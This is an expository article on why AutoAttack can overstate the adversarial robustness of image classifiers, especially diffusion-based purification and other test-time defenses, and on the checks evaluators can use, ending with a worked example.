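AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of defenses based on diffusion models. These models generate images by removing noise step by step. The defenses add noise to an incoming image, intended to drown out the attacker's change, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

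*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a defense of this kind, called DiffPure, and relied on AutoAttack to evaluate it. The paper also reported results for Square Attack alone, as a more direct check for gradient masking, and robust accuracy was higher than under the full ensemble. This does not rule out gradient masking, because DiffPure is randomized and Square Attack can fail on randomized models for reasons unrelated to robustness.

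Computing exact gradients through DiffPure's many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so its original evaluation approximated them numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead used fewer steps to remove the same amount of noise and computed the gradients through those steps directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients was 74.38% with the old gradients and 46.84% with the new ones. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.60%. A related defense, ADP, had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD. The gaps between the two attacks were smaller under the $\ell_2$ threat model, at 2.3 points for DiffPure and 6.3 for ADP.

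*ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy is 45.83% under an attack that uses the full gradients, compared with the 71.29% originally claimed. In both re-evaluations, DiffPure's robustness was about 25 points lower than claimed, but neither attack broke it completely.

The same problem can arise without randomness. SODEF, another defense that processes its input at test time, had 57.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with approximate gradients and 49.28% with full gradients. The underlying classifier had 53.69% without the defense. Although AutoAttack is described as parameter-free, the evaluator still has to choose how to compute the gradients, and in this case that choice could have determined whether SODEF appeared to raise or lower robust accuracy by about four points.

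AutoAttack's trouble with randomized models came partly from a flaw in its software. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces the flaw to code that accepted an altered image as adversarial after the model misclassified it once. The model might well classify that image correctly the next time, which would raise the measured accuracy. Choosing the altered image on which the model did worst over 20 evaluations brought AutoAttack's results close to those of PGD with averaged gradients, so a better fixed attack can close some of the gap.

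The choice of test can also change which approach looks best. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), diffusion defenses do better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with averaged gradients. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined a broader class of defenses that run an optimization for each incoming image. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary static model, and some weakened the classifier they were meant to protect.

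More recent results are mixed. *Keep It Real* (2025) covers defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One collapsed once the attacks got around its masked gradients, while two that produce realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy. Those two may be robust, or an attack that no one has tried yet may break them. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack called DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. But DiffBreak does not stay within an $\ell_p$ budget, so this result doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255.

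### Choosing defenses by a known test

A fixed test becomes less informative once people use it to choose defenses. Rearranging the definition of obscurity gives

$$R_{\text{AutoAttack}} = R^{*} + \text{obscurity to AutoAttack}$$

A researcher who tries many designs and keeps the one with the highest score selects for both true robust accuracy and obscurity. Suppose 19 designs each have a true robust accuracy of 45% and no obscurity, and the twentieth has a true robust accuracy of 20% and an obscurity of 40 points. The twentieth scores 60%, so the researcher keeps it. This can happen even if the researcher doesn't intend to cheat and doesn't know that gradient masking exists.

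Even a strong test can let through more bad defenses than good ones if good ones are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 new designs are robust and AutoAttack exposes 90% of the others. About ten bad designs pass along with the five good ones, so roughly two thirds of those that pass are not robust. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to assume that good designs are rare. Zhang and colleagues observe that all empirical defenses of this sort except adversarial training have eventually been broken.

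Training can also select for defenses that only appear robust. Boytsov and colleagues trained their denoiser on adversarial images from PGD, and it came to resist gradient-based attacks without making the model robust. A fixed attack can therefore be an inadequate test even of a defense that uses adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites Li and colleagues, who found gradient masking in TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, under some training settings.

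Defenses can also exploit the characteristics of particular attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognize AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at 8/255, and presents this as a sign that the attack is unrealistically strong. The result also means that a detector could do extremely well against AutoAttack and still fail to stop an attacker who takes the detector into account. Other defenses adjust a model's output scores to mislead attacks that depend on them, such as Square Attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks get past even leading defenses of that type.

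So far, there is little sign that selection has inflated the scores of the adversarially trained models at the top of RobustBench. Yao and colleagues found differences of at most 0.08 points on these models, more than a year after AutoAttack became public. The risk is greater for a defense that adds a new component, because each addition is another chance to interfere with the four attacks without making adversarial examples rarer.

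Adaptive evaluations are also subject to selection. Nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already survived some adaptive attack by their inventors, who could stop looking for stronger attacks once their own failed. With AutoAttack, inventors at least cannot choose a weak attack. Its weakness is that they can adjust a defense after seeing the test, which stays fixed.

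## Checks to run before accepting a high score

A high AutoAttack score may mean that a model is robust, or that the attacks failed or the model was unsuited to them. The checks below go roughly from easiest to most laborious. A score that fails one of them may still be right, but it isn't evidence of robustness until someone fixes the problem and repeats the attack.

### Whether AutoAttack suits the model

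The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its default evaluation and accepts only models for which that evaluation is usually reliable. Croce and colleagues set three restrictions, which are a good first check for any model:

1. The model's gradients must not be zero in general. A layer that rounds its inputs, for example, defeats gradient-based attacks, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker. Approximate gradients can help, but the right approximation depends on the layer, which makes this hard to standardize.
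2. The model must be deterministic. Randomness adds noise to the gradients, and averaging them doesn't always solve the problem. If the answer for one image changes between runs, robust accuracy itself also needs a different definition.
3. The model must not run an optimization for each image it classifies. Differentiating through such a loop is very difficult or expensive, so attackers usually need a combination of hand-designed losses.

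Croce and colleagues concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable figures to a complete list, and plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded models.

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the AutoAttack code, including warnings for models that break these restrictions. Before attacking, a slightly modified copy of the code on Hugging Face uses the first batch of images to check for randomness and for optimization during classification. It also checks that the model returns logits rather than probabilities, and that it has enough classes for the targeted attacks. After the attacks, it checks whether Square Attack did suspiciously well. These checks print warnings but don't stop the evaluation.

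A model can be random by accident. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a model left in training mode may still use dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. The evaluator should put the model in evaluation mode before attacking it.

AutoAttack's robustness figure can be unreliable even for a defense that meets all three restrictions. AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of two defenses that meet them, the k-winners-take-all network and the single model with a denoiser that Boytsov and colleagues built.

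### Whether the four attacks agree

AutoAttack's usual log shows only the accuracy left after each attack in turn. To compare the attacks, the evaluator has to use the option that runs each one on every image. This takes longer but can reveal an attack that failed completely.

On an ordinary adversarially trained network, attacks that use gradients should lower accuracy more than attacks that don't. Boytsov and colleagues tested three such networks on CIFAR-10. PGD with true gradients left accuracy between 42% and 53%, while a version that estimated gradients from changes in the loss left it 9 to 13 points higher. The order reversed when they put a denoiser in front of a network with standard, non-adversarial training. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks left 75% accuracy, and Square Attack left 1%.

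Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning based on this comparison after studying the k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack was far stronger than the gradient-based attacks on that network, and running it with 30 restarts lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%. The code now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (two images in 1,000) beyond the other attacks. The three robust models that Melis and colleagues tested would not have triggered it, since FAB and Square Attack together never broke more than two extra images per 1,000.

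The amount by which an added attack lowers accuracy is a poor measure of how far the score overstates robustness. Square Attack lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on the random ensemble that Boytsov and colleagues built, although AutoAttack's estimate of that model's robustness was more than 70 points too high. The results of all four attacks will also agree if they fail on the same images.

### Six signs that an attack failed

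Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators for finding failures in a gradient-based attack from how it ran. Each is linked to a known kind of failure and a remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Approximate the derivative of the layer responsible |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies greatly among nearly identical images | Average over random choices or nearby images |
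| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Use more iterations or a larger step |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Use a substitute or loss that reflects the whole defense |
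| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the change | Change the loss |

To measure instability, Pintor and colleagues draw 100 random images within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the original. With $L_0$ for the original's loss and $L_i$ for the others, they compute

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

and count the predictions as unstable if $V(x)$ is at least 10%. For incomplete optimization, they track the best loss so far and divide its improvement over the last ten iterations by its improvement over the whole run. The threshold is 1%. If the loss improved by 3.0 in total and by 0.06 in the last ten iterations, the ratio is 2%, and the attack should run for longer.

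Silent success was a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. AutoAttack has the related problem of returning the unmodified image when it finds no adversarial example. If someone attacks a substitute model and then tests the results on the real one, they never test the strongest altered version of that image, which might have fooled the real model even though it did not fool the substitute.

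The evaluator starts by checking the first two indicators on a small random sample of images, because a full attack would be pointless if the gradients were unusable. After fixing any problem, the evaluator attacks all the images and checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If these checks find no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator finally runs an attack with no limit on how much it can change the images.

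Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven published defenses, most of which they chose because earlier work had shown that the defenses' evaluations were wrong. The table gives the percent accuracy left on 100 images.

| Defense | Main failure | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
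| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Guo and colleagues, input transformations | Unstable predictions | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019) | Incomplete optimization | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues, detector | Incomplete optimization | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| Das and colleagues, JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Sotgiu and colleagues, detector | Incomplete optimization | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

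At least one indicator flagged each of the seven original evaluations, and none flagged the two sound evaluations included for comparison. At least one also flagged each of the nine APGD runs that left these defenses with more than 10% accuracy. On the detector by Sotgiu and colleagues, the DLR loss did worse than cross-entropy because the model's scores tended to be nearly equal, which made the DLR loss's denominator extremely small.

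The last indicator seems too sensitive to use alone. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more models, five of them adversarially trained. All six triggered the indicator, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But a model triggers the indicator if the unconstrained attack fails on even one of the ten sampled images, and on the five adversarially trained models it failed on two to five. For one of those five, the model by Carmon and colleagues, the automated search by Yao and colleagues found an accuracy only 0.02 points below AutoAttack's figure. On the sixth model, a defense by Stutz and colleagues that adaptive attacks have since weakened badly, the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images. The share of images that trigger the indicator is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no result.

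### Planting adversarial examples for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a modified version of the model that is certain to have adversarial examples. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness. The test works for any attack, including those that don't use gradients.

For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

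1. Create two sets of altered images, one well inside the allowed set and one exactly at the limit of the budget.
2. Run both sets through every layer of the model except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner images in one class and the images at the limit in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Attack the modified model, starting from the original image. Every image at the limit is now a valid adversarial example, so at least one exists.
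5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how easily chance alone succeeds.

The attack's score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. A high score means little if random changes do almost as well. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds nearly every time, then comparing the attack with random changes. The test becomes easier with fewer images inside the allowed set or more images at its limit.

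The difficulty of the test matters. On the defense by Mustafa and colleagues, for example, the original PGD attack and APGD succeeded less often as Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, while FAB, the strongest of the three on this model, still found an adversarial example every time.

An evaluator has to change AutoAttack before running this test on it, because the modified model has only two classes, too few for either version of the DLR loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss could be used instead, but the evaluator would then be testing a slightly different ensemble.

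A model with a detector needs two tests. In the first, the planted examples evade the detector, and the attack has to find them. In the second, the evaluator reverses the detector's decisions and plants examples that the detector would normally catch. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test but should not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defenses and flagged 11. Nobody had yet broken two of the 11:

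- The attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let the statistics of the network's normalization layers change during the attack. Freezing them and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- The attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests because it ignored the detector. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

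The test missed two cases. In an evaluation by Sen and colleagues, the attack moved images away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified model makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test can't detect this bug. The other case was feature scattering, a defense by Zhang and Wang that lost more than 20 points under AutoAttack. The test was too easy there because random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

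The test caught 11 of the 13 original evaluations, all of which were faulty. This shows that it detects weak attacks well, but not how often it would reject a good one. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, including one from AutoAttack's collection run against the defense by Zhang and Xu, so AutoAttack's 36.45% for that model may still be too high.

### Whether accuracy falls as the budget grows

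A larger perturbation budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises or levels off well above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. A deterministic classifier must give all these gray images the same label, which is correct for at most 10% of the test set, so an attack that leaves 30% accuracy at this budget must have failed on many images. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that predicts more than one class.

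Boytsov and colleagues plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget for their CIFAR-10 models. Ordinary adversarially trained networks lost accuracy quickly, while models with the denoiser lost it much more slowly and stayed above zero even at a budget of 1. An evaluator could run AutoAttack at 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 as well as at 0.5 and 1. A curve that falls to zero is reassuring, but an attack that succeeds with large changes can still miss smaller ones.

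### Adaptive attacks and outside evaluations

The next step is to design an attack for the specific model, starting with any component that distinguishes it from an ordinary adversarially trained network. While searching for adversarial images, the attacker can remove that component, approximate its derivative, or choose a loss that takes it into account. The attacker then tests the images on the full model. The inventors should also release the model and invite others to attack it, since outsiders have less reason to stop early.

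RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted model and invite outside evaluations, especially for entries with a reliability warning.

A model's rank can depend on whether its AutoAttack score or its lowest known accuracy under attack is used. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, RobustBench listed 75.28% under AutoAttack for MeanSparse, a model that adds a step to an existing adversarially trained network to simplify its internal features. The network without that step had 73.71%. But an APGD attack that used an approximate derivative for the step lowered MeanSparse to 73.10%, and it ranked second, behind the plain network. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, against 42.67% for the network it modifies, but an attack that accounted for the added step lowered it to 42.25%, below the plain network's lowest known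 figure of 42.66%.

Researchers have also begun to test whether language-model agents can write adaptive attacks. In the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, agents try to break published defenses without human help.

### Certified bounds

If a certified bound is available, it limits how much the attacks can have missed, but it helps only if it is close to AutoAttack's figure. If certified accuracy is 20% and AutoAttack reports 63%, the AutoAttack figure could be up to 43 points too high. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds off RobustBench because they are often this loose, especially for models trained without certification.

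The proof must cover the same model and at least the same set of changes. An $\ell_2$ certificate at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 does not establish robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives a Euclidean length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

which is more than three times the certified distance.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a researcher adds a new layer to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measures 61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, using 1,000 images. The same network without the layer has 50%. The separate and cumulative results for the invented model are:

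| Attack | Run alone (%) | After the attacks above it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 88 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 79 | 79 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 74 | 73 |
| Targeted FAB | 86 | 73 |
| Square Attack | 66 | 61 |

The model is deterministic, has nonzero gradients and runs no optimization, so AutoAttack is applicable. But Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack and lowered the combined robust accuracy by 12 points, far above the 0.2-point warning threshold. FAB found almost no adversarial examples. The gradients are probably misleading, so the 61% score is not yet evidence that the layer helps.

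Because the loss varies by 40% among nearly identical images, the researcher estimates each step's direction from loss values at many nearby points. The loss is still improving at the end of the attack on a quarter of the images, so the researcher also adds more iterations. With both changes, APGD lowers accuracy to 41%. In the test with planted adversarial examples, the improved attack scores 0.97, compared with 0.52 for the original APGD and 0.35 for random changes. At a budget of 0.5, the improved attack lowers accuracy to zero, while AutoAttack leaves it at 35%, which would be impossible if AutoAttack were working properly.

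Finally, the researcher writes an adaptive attack that ignores the new layer when computing gradients, then tests the resulting images on the full model. The model still classifies 33% of them correctly. No certified bound is available.

The researcher can now claim only that robust accuracy is at most 33% on these images. The apparent gain of 11 points has disappeared. The layer has probably made the network less robust, since AutoAttack's 50% for the ordinary adversarially trained network is likely to be close to that network's true robust accuracy. Unless the layer has some other benefit, the researcher should remove it.
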